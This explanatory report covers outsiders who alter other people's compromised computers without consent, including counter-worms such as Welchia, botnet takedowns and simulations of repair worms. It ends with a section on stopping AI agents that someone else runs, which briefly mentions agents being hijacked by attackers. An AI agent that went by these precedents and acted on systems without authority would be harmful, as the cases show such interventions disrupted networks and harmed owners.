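# Intervening in other people's compromised or dangerous computers without their consent

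## What it means to fix someone else's computer without consent

Remediation without consent means removing, repairing, isolating or disabling something on a computer whose owner has not agreed to it. Outsiders have done this for more than twenty years, mostly to machines that criminals had taken over and were using against other people. Anonymous programmers have released repair programs that spread by themselves. Police forces have deleted malicious software under court order, and internet providers have cut infected customers off from most of the network. AI agents, which act on computers with little supervision, now raise the related question of when and how an outsider may stop an agent that somebody else is running.

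In a typical case, an intruder might have broken into a small accounting firm's only server some months ago through a flaw the firm had never fixed. The server now sends fraudulent email to strangers and offers a malicious download to people who visit the firm's website. The people harmed have no access to the server. The firm could have it cleaned within a day or so, but the website still loads and the staff notice nothing wrong, so they have no reason to look.

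The U.S. Department of Justice's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026) describes a real network of this kind. Criminals planted a program called Gootloader on servers, including some that ran ordinary WordPress websites, and it has infected at least 25,000 computers since 2018. The criminals sold access to infected computers to ransomware gangs, who typically lock a victim's files and demand payment. The department counts at least 44 American ransomware victims and about $28.8 million in losses. With a court's authorization, investigators removed the malware from over 100 servers. These servers were used earlier in the attacks, before the ransomware reached the victims who bore those losses.

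### Why the owner does not act

In economics, an externality is a cost that one party's decision puts on others, and insecure computers are a standard example. Moore wrote in *The Economics of Cybersecurity* (2010) that a computer in a botnet (a group of infected computers controlled by an attacker) ends up "harming others more than the host". One of Moore's examples is the Reactor Mailer botnet, which ran from 2007 to 2009. At its peak it sent more than 180 billion spam messages a day, 60 percent of the world total, and at least 220,000 infected computers took part each day. That is up to about 800,000 messages per computer per day, nearly all of them a nuisance to people other than the computer's owner.

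The fullest early account of these incentives is *Economics of Malware* (van Eeten and Bauer, 2008), an OECD working paper that drew on interviews with 57 professionals. Van Eeten and Bauer found that lax security among end users, from households to large retailers and government bodies, caused some of the worst externalities, and that owners often did not know their machines were infected. They also noted that much malware steals from the owner of the infected machine, for instance by searching it for financial data, and that a machine left open to malware that harms others is open to this kind too. Owners therefore have a reason to secure their machines but fail to see it, which van Eeten and Bauer treat as a problem of incomplete information rather than missing incentives.

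Owners' ignorance is only part of the problem, so telling them about an infection is not enough. *Evaluating the Impact of AbuseHUB on Botnet Mitigation* (2016), a study of a Dutch clearing house that passes infection reports to internet providers, concluded that collecting such data and notifying customers is necessary but not sufficient. One reason is probably that many infections go unreported. People whom van Eeten and Bauer interviewed estimated that the abuse reports internet providers receive concern only a fraction of the infected machines on their networks. Another reason is that some owners who are notified lack the skill to carry out the repair.

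Nobody knows precisely how many computers are compromised. Van Eeten and Bauer mention estimates as high as one computer in five, while the AbuseHUB study cites roughly one percent of Windows PCs at any moment. The estimates come from different years and methods, but either would mean millions of machines.

### The basic terms

The program on the accounting firm's server is malware, software that serves an intruder or does harm. A worm is malware that copies itself from machine to machine without anyone's help. A counter-worm spreads the same way, but to remove malware or close a flaw. The best-known example is Welchia, which appeared in 2003. A patch is a change to software that closes a flaw in it, and the accounting firm's troubles began because nobody had installed one.

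Intruders who break into a web server often leave behind a web shell, a small program that lets them give the server commands later. The US National Security Agency's *Detect & Prevent Cyber Attackers from Exploiting Web Servers via Web Shell Malware* (2020) notes that these commands commonly travel over HTTPS, the encrypted protocol used for ordinary web browsing. An owner who glances at the traffic may therefore mistake them for normal visits to the site.

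In most botnets, the infected machines get their instructions from a command server controlled by the attacker. Defenders can redirect the machines to a sinkhole, a server that receives their traffic instead. This cuts the attacker off and gives defenders a list of infected addresses, since the machines now contact the sinkhole when they check for instructions. NCSC Ireland, the Irish government's cybersecurity center, describes how national response teams receive data from police sinkholes and use it to get more machines cleaned.

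An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools and accounts to carry out a task by itself. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, similarly describes agent systems as capable of autonomous actions that affect real-world systems.

### From a warning to a shutdown

Outsiders can take a range of measures, but public debate tends to lump them together. Herpig (2021), in *Active Cyber Defense Operations*, a study of government-led measures, complains of a "false binary" between highly intrusive operations and leaving things as they are. Herpig's proposed criteria for judging a measure include how intrusive it is and whether it can be reversed. The table applies two similar criteria to the main forms of intervention, starting with the mildest.

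| Form of intervention | Does it touch the owner's machine? | Can the intervener undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the owner | No | Nothing to undo |
| Blocking harmful traffic | No, it acts on the network | Yes, by lifting the block |
| Quarantining the connection | No, but the owner loses most internet access | Yes, by restoring the connection |
| Taking over the command server | Usually not | Mostly, though the attacker may rebuild in the meantime |
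| Deleting the malware | Yes | Only if the intervener kept a copy |
| Changing settings or patching | Yes | Often, unless the change broke something |
| Disabling the machine | Yes | A shutdown yes, erased data no |

Several of these entries are hard to classify. Quarantine usually means that a provider moves the customer to a restricted connection, called a walled garden, until someone deals with the infection. This changes nothing on the computer, but Herpig counts as intrusive any measure that interferes with the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system, and a business that loses its connection for two days has lost availability. Deleting one small malicious file may trouble the same business far less, even though the intervener has to access its server to do it.

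Taking over the command server is the hardest form of intervention to classify, because whoever controls the server can send commands to the infected machines. An intervener can use the server just to keep the attacker out, or can also instruct every machine to uninstall the malware, a use Herpig lists too. In the 2021 operation against the Emotet botnet, as Herpig recounts, the authorities first gained control of the attacker's infrastructure. They then acted on the victims' computers as well, quarantining the malware there and changing its settings so that it reported to a server for gathering evidence.

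Sality, a botnet that dates from 2003, had no central command server to capture because its infected machines passed orders among themselves. The Record's *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted* reports that in the late summer of 2026 the security company CrowdStrike, working with American and European authorities, got false information into the infected machines' contact lists. More than 15,000 computers lost contact with each other and with the attacker. The operation worked by altering data on thousands of privately owned machines, although the US Justice Department described it as a sinkhole operation, which sounds like something that happens on the network.

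The malware stayed on those machines. The Shadowserver Foundation, a nonprofit that tracks infections, is working with internet providers and national response teams to find and alert the owners. The Online Trust Alliance's *Rebuilding Trust* (2013) defines remediation as removing malicious software from a device and returning it to a safe operating state. The Sality operation was containment under that narrower definition, and remediation still depends on 15,000 owners reading and acting on a message.

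Deleting a web shell leaves open the flaw the intruder used, so the intruder may return. Patching closes the flaw, but it changes software the owner's business may depend on, and an outsider can rarely know in advance what else on the machine relies on the old version. A forced shutdown is the surest way to stop the harm, but it also stops whatever the machine was doing for its owner. That is a minor matter for a home computer but could be grave for one in a hospital.

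### Who steps in, and on what authority

The owner is the person or organization the affected computer belongs to, and the intervener is the outsider who acts on it. Sometimes there is also a host, a company whose machines run someone else's software. If the accounting firm had rented space in a data center, the data center company would be the host, and it could probably switch the website off under the rental contract.

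Volunteers, companies, internet providers and police have all intervened in other people's computers. In 2012 the Honeynet Project, a group of security researchers, weighed the risks and benefits and decided to take down the Kelihos botnet. The group's *Ethics in Computer Security Research* (2012) explains that decision and introduces a draft code of conduct for similar work. It also notes that another botnet, Zeus, might call for legal action instead.

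*With Great Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2015) observes that private parties had carried out many takedowns by technical means alone, often without police involvement, legal process or outside review. Police operations also depended on private help, and the Gootloader and Sality cases suggest that they still do. Shadowserver assisted in both, and CrowdStrike did the technical work against Sality.

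An intervener's authority can come from the owner's consent, a contract or a court order. Consent is the simplest source, but if the owner accepts an offer of help, the case falls outside this report's subject. Internet providers usually rely on their contract with the customer. Police in the United States ask a judge for a warrant, as the FBI did in 2021 before it deleted web shells from private mail servers. Some interveners, such as people who write counter-worms, have no authority.

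Herpig is wary of relying on the consent that a sensible owner would have given. Most owners whose machines the authorities cleaned in 2021 would likely have agreed, Herpig writes, but nobody can simply assume cooperation from people who have not given it. Dittrich (2015), in slides on a scale of responses to attacks, also draws the line at actual cooperation. Level 4 of that scale covers action on things outside one's own authority without the cooperation of their owners or operators. It includes disabling malware, along with retribution and preemptive attack. The grouping seems harsh on someone who only wants to clean a server, but the owner may find it hard to tell that person from an attacker.

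Official status does not guarantee that an intervention is legal. Some policy and legal scholars, including Herpig, argued that the German federal police may have acted illegally in the Emotet operation because German law did not permit the agency to conduct this kind of active defense.

### How an AI agent differs from an infected machine

The owner's consent can look like a formality when an outsider removes an intruder's program from an infected server, because the owner is a victim. On an accounting firm's server, for example, the program does nothing for the firm, and the firm loses nothing if the outsider deletes it cleanly.

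An AI agent has an operator, the person or organization that runs it and sets its task, and the operator may want it to keep running. NIST notes that agents can now work autonomously for hours, write and debug code, manage email and shop for goods. An outsider who stops one partway through a task may destroy work that the operator asked for and paid for. An agent may also have no separate malware to remove, unlike the firm's server, where the website and the malware are different programs. The same model, working on the same task, can produce both the useful result and the break-in. An intervener might take away one of the agent's accounts or tools, but otherwise can't stop the harm without also stopping the useful work.

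The contrast doesn't always hold, because an operator may know as little about what an agent is doing overnight as the accounting firm knows about its server, and may be grateful for a call. An attacker can also hijack an agent, which makes its operator a victim too. But some operators will hear the complaint, disagree with it and leave the agent running. The precedents from malware offer little guidance for that situation, because hardly any owner defends an infection.

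Agents also tend to depend on more companies than an office server does. Many run on a hosting company's machines, and many rely on a model provider, the company that serves the underlying AI model. Either company may be able to stop an agent under its own contract with the operator, without entering any computer the operator owns. For an office server, the nearest equivalent is the internet provider.

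### What the evidence can show

The public record on these interventions is uneven. Case reports on counter-worms can show how a well-meant repair goes wrong, but they would include little about a repair that worked quietly. Mathematical models and exercises on test networks can show whether a self-spreading repair would spread faster than a worm, if the assumptions about the network hold. Warrants and affidavits are the best source on what police asked to do and what a judge allowed. But investigators write them before acting, so information about what happened afterwards comes mostly from announcements by the agencies and companies involved, which have an interest in reporting success.

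Controlled trials, in which a provider quarantines a random subset of infected customers and only notifies the rest, come closest to showing that a measure caused the cleanup. The comparison matters because, according to the AbuseHUB study, automatic cleanup resolves many infections without any action by the provider. A police operation that cleans every machine on its list at once leaves no comparison group.

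Statutes and court decisions establish what an intervener may lawfully do, and ethical arguments bear on whether acting would be right, but neither can show that an intervention works. For AI agents, the main evidence is incident records, many of which come from a company or institute that had a part in the incident. These records can show who was able to stop an agent and what they did. They don't reliably show how often agents cause such harm, because they omit incidents that nobody noticed or disclosed.

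## Case reports: Welchia and other unauthorized repair programs

Welchia, also called Nachi, was a worm that removed the hostile worm Blaster from Windows computers and tried to install Microsoft's patch for the flaw that Blaster used. It appeared on August 18, 2003, a week after Blaster, and disrupted networks at the US Navy, the State Department and Air Canada. Two smaller programs had attempted similar repairs in 2001. Several people later made similar repairs to home routers and cameras, though one destroyed the devices instead.

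### The Blaster outbreak

Microsoft disclosed the flaw in July 2003 and offered a patch. Blaster began to spread 26 days later, according to *Nachi to the Rescue?* (Griffith, 2004), a paper written for a security certification. The worm traveled over network connections, so no one had to open an email. CBS News reported in *New Worms On Cyber-Prowl* that it slowed the internet and made computers restart around the world, but that its planned attack on a Microsoft website did no harm.

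Estimates of how many computers it infected vary widely. Naraine's *Blaster ‘Fixer’ Worm Sprouts New Versions* (2003) reports that the security company Symantec had counted about 572,000 infections by August 18. The Register's *Blaster variant offers ‘fix’ for pox-ridden PCs* gives more than 1.4 million, a figure that Symantec's rival Network Associates drew from users of its firewall software. Robert Graham, writing for Errata Security (2013), put the total at well over 10 million. Graham dismissed estimates as low as 100,000 because the US Defense Department alone had more infections than that.

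### What Welchia did to a computer

Welchia entered computers through the same flaw as Blaster, or through an older one in Microsoft's web server software. It deleted Blaster if the worm was present, downloaded the patch from Microsoft's update site, installed it and restarted the computer. It then used the machine to look for other computers to infect.

The worm was designed to remove itself in 2004. Ken Dunham of the security company iDefense told Naraine he took this as a sign that the author wanted the worm to run until most computers had the patch. The worm relied on each computer's own clock for the date, so the antivirus company F-Secure suggested removing it by setting the clock to 2004 and restarting.

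An expiry date is a real precaution, but Welchia's was four and a half months away, far too late to limit the damage, most of which came within days. Some copies also remained active after that date. A successor, Nachi.B, targeted the MyDoom worms of early 2004, and eWeek's *Next-Generation Nachi Worm Offers Political Message* reported then that the original was still circulating.

### Where the repair failed

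Microsoft found that the worm installed the patch improperly, and warned in *Virus alert about the Nachi worm* that a computer might remain open to the original flaw and have trouble installing the genuine patch later. *The Welchia Worm* (Bransfield, 2003) attributes the faulty installation to the worm's failure to check properly whether a machine already had the earlier updates that the patch required.

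Griffith lists more faults. Welchia removed only the original Blaster, although two variants were already circulating. It patched only certain language versions of Windows, and it never fixed the web server flaw it used to spread. A computer could therefore go through the whole procedure, including the restart, and still be vulnerable.

Welchia left some machines worse off. *'White Hat' Worm Tries to Remove Blaster* (Bekker, 2003) reported Symantec's warning that the worm crashed a Windows service on computers running Windows 2000 and left a file-transfer server on every machine it infected. The server is hard to excuse in a program meant to improve security.

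The patch was also hard for owners to see or undo. Microsoft explained that it did not appear in the usual list of installed programs because the worm had installed it without keeping copies of the old files. The patch left an entry in the system's event log, but few home users would have opened that log.

### Networks taken down

Most of the reported harm came from the worm's search for new machines. Each infected computer sent short messages to a large block of addresses to see which would answer, and hundreds of computers doing this inside one organization can fill the network. InternetNews' *‘Friendly’ Welchia Worm Wreaking Havoc* quotes Symantec on "severe disruptions" inside large companies, where the traffic also hindered staff who were still cleaning up after Blaster. Symantec sold protection against worms and had reason to sound alarmed, but the organizations' own accounts support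 its description.

The Navy's case is the most telling because its up-to-date antivirus software had kept Blaster out but did not recognize Welchia. According to Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003), Welchia nearly halted web services on 50,000 PCs, on a network with about 97,000 users. It also clogged email and some shared drives. In Route Fifty's *Navy fences in Welchia worm* (2003), the Navy said the trouble stayed within the unclassified part of the network. A consultant quoted in Nextgov's *Virus worms into NMCI* (2003) believed the network had never gone down before in its couple of years of operation. Weaver (2003), a computer scientist at Berkeley, passed on a report that three quarters of the network had been unusable and called this the "final nail in the coffin" for defensive worms.

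The Navy already had Microsoft's patch and had planned to install it that week, but was still testing it because earlier patches had caused problems. Welchia forced the patch onto machines whose administrators had deliberately held it back, before testing was finished. Even so, the Navy captain who spoke to Route Fifty mostly regretted that the Navy hadn't pushed the patch out two days earlier.

Welchia hit the State Department on September 23, five weeks after the worm first appeared. The department shut down its unclassified system at noon to protect it and gradually restored service until 9 p.m., according to Nextgov's *Worm hits State Dept* (2003). During those nine hours, embassies and consulates could not run background checks on visa applicants. The database used for the checks held more than 12.8 million records, and CBS News' *Virus Shuts Down U.S. Visa System* reported that no backup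 was immediately available. CBS wrote that the government was briefly unable to issue visas, but a department spokesman told Nextgov that posts could still issue them to applicants who had already passed the check. A spokesperson quoted in InternetNews' *Welchia Hits State Department Computers* said the system was working normally by that evening.

Air Canada's reservation systems failed on August 19, and passengers in Vancouver stood in long lines to check in by hand. In Kentucky the worm reached hundreds, possibly thousands, of state government computers and interfered with vehicle registration, Medicaid, food stamps and child support. A Kentucky official told CBS News that the worm did nothing "real harmful" to a PC, but that its traffic could slow one so much that it might as well be off.

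Welchia also infected cash machines at two financial institutions. Poulsen (2003) described this as the first confirmed case of malicious code on such machines. The infected machines' scanning set off the institutions' intrusion detection systems, which automatically cut the machines off. Diebold, the manufacturer, would not name the customers, and Abreu reported that the number of machines shut down was unknown.

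Bransfield, a contractor at a government body that asked to remain anonymous, gives the closest account from inside an affected organization. The worm arrived on the laptop of a senior engineer who had just returned from a business trip. The engineer had tried to install Microsoft's patch, but the installation failed because the laptop lacked an earlier update. Bransfield found the laptop late in the evening and disconnected it, but did not clean it. The contractors had no administrator access to it, and they could have lost their contract for altering a machine that held sensitive contract material. The engineer was annoyed the next morning to find it offline. By then the worm had infected other machines. The operations center eventually lost about four hours, and a neighboring office of roughly 1,000 users lost about ten.

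Welchia's author, by contrast, altered hundreds of thousands of machines without knowing what was on any of them.

### The people who were glad of it

Many people liked the idea at first. *RPC DCOM Cleanup Worm Appears* (UnderAttack, 2003), posted on the technology forum Slashdot the day the worm came out, drew hundreds of comments. One reader compared the worm to white blood cells, and another called it probably the best virus news in a long time. A third, whose parents lived in the countryside and had almost certainly not patched their computer, would not have minded if Welchia did it for them.

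The worm could have helped owners like those parents, because they did not know about the flaw and nobody was going to fix it soon. But their child's approval does not amount to their consent. The enthusiasm also came before most of the outages were public, though one commenter warned within minutes that even a well-meant worm could bring down networks and make innocent people pay for the bandwidth.

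A less obvious objection in the same discussion was that a silent repair can hide an earlier break-in. Other attackers besides Blaster exploited the flaw, so a machine that Welchia patched might already have had another intruder on it. An administrator who scanned it afterwards would find the flaw closed, conclude that the machine had never been vulnerable, and look no further. An owner who installs the patch late at least knows that the machine was exposed until then.

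### How many infections it prevented

Nobody knows how many infections Welchia prevented, because successful repairs went unreported. Nextgov reported that it had spread to hundreds of thousands of computers by late September. All of them had lacked a patch that had been available for at least a month, so if the repair worked on even half, it provided a substantial benefit by closing the flaw on many machines whose owners had not done so.

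The course of the Blaster outbreak doesn't show whether Welchia reduced infections either. Symantec told Naraine on August 18 that Blaster infections had fallen by 15 to 20 percent over the previous 48 hours, and that the worm was spreading at about 15 percent of its peak rate. Welchia had barely started spreading by then. Any later decline could have come from Welchia, from owners installing the patch themselves or from administrators blocking the traffic, and there was no comparable group of computers unexposed to Welchia.

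The record of harm also has gaps. Diebold kept its customers' names private, and Bransfield's employer allowed an account only if the employer was not named. Large organizations have staff who can identify a worm and spokespeople reporters can call. A family whose PC kept crashing that August could have blamed Blaster, Welchia or an aging machine, and would probably have told only the repair shop.

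Bransfield concluded that Welchia caused many more problems than it solved. That is very likely right for organizations like the Navy, which had their own technicians and a patch already on the way, but there is too little evidence to judge whether it is true for home computers.

### Cheese and Code Green

Cheese spread among Linux servers in May 2001. It entered through a back door left by an earlier worm called Lion, then tried to close it. Its author said in a note inside the program that the code was written without malicious intent, "to try and do some good". Lee (2001) passed the note on to a security mailing list in *Cheese Worm*.

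Cheese's repair was crude. Kevin Houle of CERT/CC, the computer emergency team at Carnegie Mellon University, told Computerworld that it would not succeed in every case (*New worm tries to fix infected Linux systems*). According to The Register, Cheese also stopped every running program of a certain type, whether or not an intruder had started it. Raiu, an analyst at the antivirus company Kaspersky, points out in *Net Worm.Linux.cheese* that Cheese left open the flaws that had let the intruder in. Raiu also believed that a different worm, Ramen, had infected the servers, which would mean that Cheese's author had misidentified the infection.

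Lewis, a system administrator, saw nothing malicious in Cheese but called it a "pointless noble effort", since attackers would probably break into the same servers again. eWeek's *Crackers* added that administrators would have to rebuild the servers from scratch anyway, because nobody could tell what else was on them. These reports don't name any organization that Cheese disrupted or give the number of servers it reached.

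Houle also observed that hostile worms had closed back doors before, so that their attackers could keep control of the machines and shut out rivals. An owner who finds a back door closed therefore can't tell from that alone whether someone closed it to help or to keep control of the machine.

Code Green, also from 2001, searched for web servers infected with the Code Red worm and tried to patch them. The Register wrote that it spread only to servers that had themselves scanned a machine carrying it, which would have made it far less aggressive than Welchia, but that description better fits CRclean, a separate program from the same period. Fisher (2003), in *Security Experts Decry Good Worm*, credits another worm, Code Blue, with repairing Code Red infections. The reports disagree about which program did what, and they contain no figures for how far Code Green spread, how often it worked or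 how much damage it did.

### Wifatch and Hajime

Later interveners turned to routers, cameras and video recorders. These devices often shipped with a default password that owners never changed, and they usually kept working when infected.

A researcher noticed Linux.Wifatch on a home router in 2014, and Symantec published an analysis the following year. The program removed other malware, shut off a remote-login service that attackers commonly used, and left a message telling the owner to change the password and update the device's software. It apparently could not protect one make of video recorder, so it set those devices to restart every week, which would clear out any malware held only in memory. A group calling itself the White Team later claimed responsibility for the program and published source code for it.

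Symantec estimated that Wifatch was on tens of thousands of devices. It had monitored the program's network for months without seeing anything malicious, which makes this one of the better-checked cases. No well-documented outage has been linked to Wifatch. But the program contained back doors through which its developers could send new commands. Although the developers had protected these against use by other people, the devices' owners had to rely on their assurances about what commands they would send.

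Hajime, which researchers found in October 2016, had a similar aim. It blocked several connections that other malware used to get in, and displayed a message in which its author claimed to be "just a white hat", a hacker with good intentions. In April 2017 Symantec estimated that it had infected tens of thousands of devices, while Kaspersky counted almost 300,000. Neither company found any code for attacking third parties.

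Hajime protected a device only until it restarted. A restart wiped the program from memory and returned the device to its old settings and password, leaving it vulnerable to other worms again. The owner could therefore undo the repair by unplugging the device, but a power cut would have the same effect. The author could also have added an attack function at any time and used the infected devices as a large botnet.

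### The MikroTik routers

In 2018 a Russian-speaking system administrator known as Alexey claimed to have protected more than 100,000 routers made by the Latvian company MikroTik. The company had released a patch that April, but many owners had not installed it, and criminals were taking over their routers. Alexey logged in to exposed routers without using a worm and, rather than installing the patch, added firewall rules that blocked access from outside the owner's local network. Alexey then left a comment explaining the flaw and giving the address of a Telegram channel.

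The news site ZDNet reported the claim in October 2018. The total came from Alexey, and no independent count has confirmed it. He said that only about 50 owners contacted him, and that a few thanked him but most were outraged.

The fifty replies are weak evidence about the rest of the 100,000 owners, most of whom probably never saw the comment. Still, they suggest that people who discover an unrequested repair are less grateful than Slashdot's readers expected to be. The change may also have locked out owners who managed their routers from elsewhere, although there is no public tally of such complaints. Owners who objected could delete the rules.

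### BrickerBot

BrickerBot disabled insecure devices instead of repairing them. The security company Radware discovered it in March 2017, when the company's decoy device recorded 1,895 attempts to disable it over four days. The program corrupted a device's storage and cut its connection, often leaving it useless, or "bricked". Its author, who used the name Janit0r, called the project "Internet Chemotherapy" and said its purpose was to keep such devices out of botnets like Mirai, which had used cameras and routers to knock major websites offline in 2016.

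In April 2017 the author claimed to have disabled more than two million devices, and when announcing retirement that December, claimed a total of more than ten million. Radware's recordings confirm that the attacks took place and show what they were designed to do, but they don't confirm either total. Many owners would have thrown away a dead camera and bought another, perhaps with the same default password.

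Some of the damage became public. In April 2017 customers of Sierra Tel, a small Californian telephone and internet company, lost their connections when an attack disabled their modems. The company took nearly two weeks to restore service, and customers had to bring in their modems for repair or replacement. The BrickerBot author claimed a part in the attack. That summer a similar attack hit tens of thousands of modems in India, and the author claimed that one too.

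The owner of a disabled device has to pay for a replacement, and if the device is a modem, the household loses its internet and sometimes its telephone service. Janit0r argued that the devices would otherwise have harmed strangers, but no one could know which of them would have.

### How the cases compare

The table compares the seven cases on four points. In the testing column, "No evidence" means that no public record shows a trial on the range of machines affected. The authors may have done some testing in private.

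| Case | Did it spread by itself? | Could the owner reverse it? | Did the author test it? | Could owners hold the author to account? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese (2001) | Yes | Partly, by restoring settings | No evidence | No, anonymous |
| Code Green (2001) | Yes | Unclear | No evidence | No, author used a pseudonym |
| Welchia (2003) | Yes | The worm yes, the patch not easily | No evidence, and it failed on many versions of Windows | No, anonymous |
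| Wifatch (2014) | Yes | Yes, by resetting the device | No evidence, though the code was later published | No, group used a pseudonym |
| Hajime (2016) | Yes | Yes, by restarting the device | No evidence | No, anonymous |
| BrickerBot (2017) | No, it disabled its targets and moved on | Often not | No evidence | No, author used a pseudonym |
| MikroTik routers (2018) | No, one person made the changes | Yes, by deleting the rules | No evidence | Barely, through a Telegram channel |

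Welchia caused the worst network outages because it spread by itself, and every machine it repaired began searching for more. Wifatch and Hajime also spread by themselves, but there are no comparable reports of them taking networks down. BrickerBot did severe damage without copying itself onto its targets. The harm a program does seems to depend at least as much on how much traffic it creates and whether owners can recover their devices as on how it spreads.

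The lack of testing is understandable but harder to excuse. The Navy could try out a patch on its own computers before installing it and stop if something broke, whereas someone who releases a counter-worm doesn't know which machines it will reach and cannot recall it. But a trial on a few dozen varied computers would probably have revealed mistakes like Welchia's failures on certain language versions of Windows.

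None of the programmers offered to pay for damage, and most gave owners no way to ask what had changed on their machines. A programmer who came forward would have faced considerable legal risk and would also have had to answer to Air Canada's passengers and Sierra Tel's customers.

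## Models and exercises: would a self-spreading repair program work?

The people who released Welchia and similar programs published no trials, but researchers have collected objections to such programs, simulated races between hostile and repairing worms, and asked officials to play through a crisis involving AI agents. The simulations suggest that a repair program released a few minutes after a fast worm protects very few machines unless it spreads faster than the worm.

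### Bontchev's twelve objections

The idea was already old when Welchia appeared. For *Are "Good" Computer Viruses Still a Bad Idea?* (1994), Bontchev, then at the University of Hamburg, asked members of an online forum about viruses why they disliked the idea of a beneficial virus. Bontchev sorted their answers into six technical, four ethical or legal, and two psychological objections. "Virus" here covers any program that copies itself, including a worm.

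Bontchev thought a self-spreading repair program could avoid most of the objections if it entered only computers whose owners had invited it. The table covers the harder case, in which the owner has not agreed.

| Objection | Kind | Could a careful author meet it without the owner's consent? |
|---|---|---|
| The author cannot control where it spreads | Technical | Partly, with limits on where and how long it runs |
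| Antivirus software cannot tell it from a hostile program | Technical | No, unless antivirus companies cooperate |
| It uses up the machine's resources | Technical | Partly, by spreading slowly |
| The author cannot recall it to fix a bug | Technical | Partly, but a channel for corrections is also a back door |
| It may clash with other software | Technical | Partly, by testing on many kinds of machine |
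| An ordinary program could do the same job | Technical | Only on machines that ordinary updates don't reach |
| It changes people's data without permission | Legal and ethical | No |
| It may void the owner's right to technical support | Legal and ethical | Rarely, since most repairs alter other software |
| An attacker could adapt it | Legal and ethical | Partly, by protecting it against alteration |
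| It gives irresponsible virus writers an excuse | Legal and ethical | No |
| Owners lose trust in their machines | Psychological | Partly, by telling them what changed |
| People think all viruses are bad | Psychological | Yes, by calling it something else |

Some of these objections came from experience. In 1982 two researchers at Xerox built a program that spread to idle workstations on a local network and used them for useful calculations. Copies left running overnight sometimes became corrupted and crashed machines across the network, so the researchers stopped the experiments. Bontchev's center once heard from a lawyer with poor eyesight who relied on software that enlarged on-screen text. After a fairly harmless virus infected the lawyer's computer, the software's maker refused all support until the lawyer removed the virus and reinstalled the software from clean originals. A company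 might also refuse support after a well-meant repair.

Asking for permission on the spot may not help. Bontchev imagines the program running on a hospital computer that controls life-critical equipment. It pauses an urgent task to ask whether it may proceed, and if nobody is at the keyboard to answer, the patient could die.

In Bontchev's own scheme, the program does nothing unless the owner sends a signed request, and it also has to prove its identity. The closest working example was a company network that checked each PC at login, offered it the latest antivirus software and refused access if the user declined. Bontchev admitted that most people would not call this a virus.

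A repair program that needs an invitation would not have helped the accounting firm with the infected server, because its staff had no reason to send one. In *Benevolent Worms* (2008), Schneier wrote that repair worms are appealing because nobody has to persuade owners to do anything, and he rejected the idea for the same reason. A later white paper from the security company ESET proposed that governments also use Bontchev's list to check any plan to deploy malicious code of their own.

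### How much a late start costs

*Worm vs. Worm* (Castaneda, Sezer and Xu, 2004) proposed turning a captured worm into an "anti-worm" that would disinfect the machines the original had reached. The paper evaluated the method on three real worms, Code Red, Blaster and Slammer, and simulated several ways for the anti-worm to spread. It found the method effective in simulation, but with important limitations.

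One difficulty is that a repair program would have little time to act. *Peer to Peer Networks for Defense Against Internet Worms* models a worm spreading among 85,000 vulnerable machines, where each infected machine infects 1.5 others per minute. Growth is exponential at first, so the worm needs roughly eight minutes to spread through them (the natural logarithm of 85,000, which is 11.3, divided by 1.5). The real Slammer worm reached 75,000 machines in ten minutes.

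In *White Worms Don't Work*, Weaver and Ellis (2006) simulated how delay reduces the number of machines a repair worm can save. They scattered 300,000 vulnerable machines among the internet's roughly 4.3 billion possible addresses, and each infected machine tried 200 addresses a second. Once the hostile worm had infected a set share of the machines, they released an equally fast repair worm from a single computer. If they waited until 0.1 percent or more were infected, the repair worm made a negligible difference. At 0.01 percent, or 30 machines, it saved less than 3 percent of the machines in the median run. Even if released at the same moment as the hostile worm, it would save only half the machines on average.

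A short calculation shows why. At these settings an infected machine takes about 72 seconds on average to find its first new victim, so the hostile worm reaches 30 machines in around four minutes. After that, both worms grow at the same rate and compete for the same vulnerable machines. The hostile worm keeps its lead of roughly 30 to 1 until no vulnerable machines are left, so the repair worm ends up with about one machine in 31.

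The result depends heavily on the assumption that the two worms spread equally fast. By the same arithmetic, a repair worm that spread twice as fast would protect about 95 percent of the machines despite starting four minutes late. Weaver and Ellis assumed equal speed because a malicious author could copy any technique that made a repair worm faster. That is sensible when planning for a capable attacker, but not every attacker tries to make a worm spread as fast as possible. They note that Blaster, for example, scanned for new machines slowly.

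Even so, someone would have to notice an outbreak when it had reached 30 machines worldwide and have a repair ready to send. According to Weaver and Ellis, the best detection systems of the time raised a false alarm slightly more than once a day. An automatic defense that relied on such a system could release a worm onto strangers' computers nearly every day when there was no outbreak.

The repair also takes time. *Effective Delayed Patching for Transient Malware Control on Networks* (2025) points out that a fix may take days or weeks to develop and that installing it adds a further delay, which earlier research largely ignored. One of its examples is Heartbleed, a flaw that let attackers read secret keys from a server's memory. Administrators had to install the patch, replace the keys and revoke the old certificate. If a worm had installed only the patch, attackers who had already copied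 the keys could still have used them.

### The traffic a repair creates

A repair worm that searches for machines the way a hostile one does puts the same load on the network. In the Weaver and Ellis simulation, 300,000 machines each trying 200 addresses a second would send 60 million probes a second, whichever worm they were running. If the repair worm spread twice as fast because it probed twice as often, the total would nearly double. The repair worm would save most of the machines but could still bring down their networks.

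Weaver and Ellis argued that a counter-worm released alongside Slammer, whose main harm was the traffic it generated, would have been just as disruptive, at least until it stopped spreading. A repair worm could be designed to slow down when the network was busy, but a hostile worm that did not slow down would then reach vulnerable machines first. The repair worm Welchia was neither fast nor restrained, and its scanning did more damage to networks than Blaster's.

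*Models and Analysis of Active Worm Defense* treats this as a trade-off. It compares defenses by how many machines they protect, how much bandwidth they and the worm use together, and how intense the scanning becomes at its peak. The paper suggests that such defenses may be immediately useful on dedicated networks owned by one company or government agency. There, the organization burdened by the traffic also decides whether to accept it.

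### Cleaning up an old infection

Speed is less important against many infections. Gootloader, for example, has been infecting computers since 2018, so a delay of minutes or even months would matter much less for a program that could remove it. The simulation has little bearing on removing existing infections, because it measured how many uninfected machines the repair worm reached first.

Weaver and Ellis also objected to cleanup on the grounds that hostile worms tend to close the hole they came in through, as Houle had noticed. A repair worm can then get in only if its author knows of another flaw, the hostile program has a weakness of its own, or the attacker was careless. Welchia did remove Blaster, so such openings exist, but an intervener can't count on them. Weaver and Ellis also doubted that Welchia was well-meant, because they saw its back door as malicious and its patching as a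 way to get rid of a competitor.

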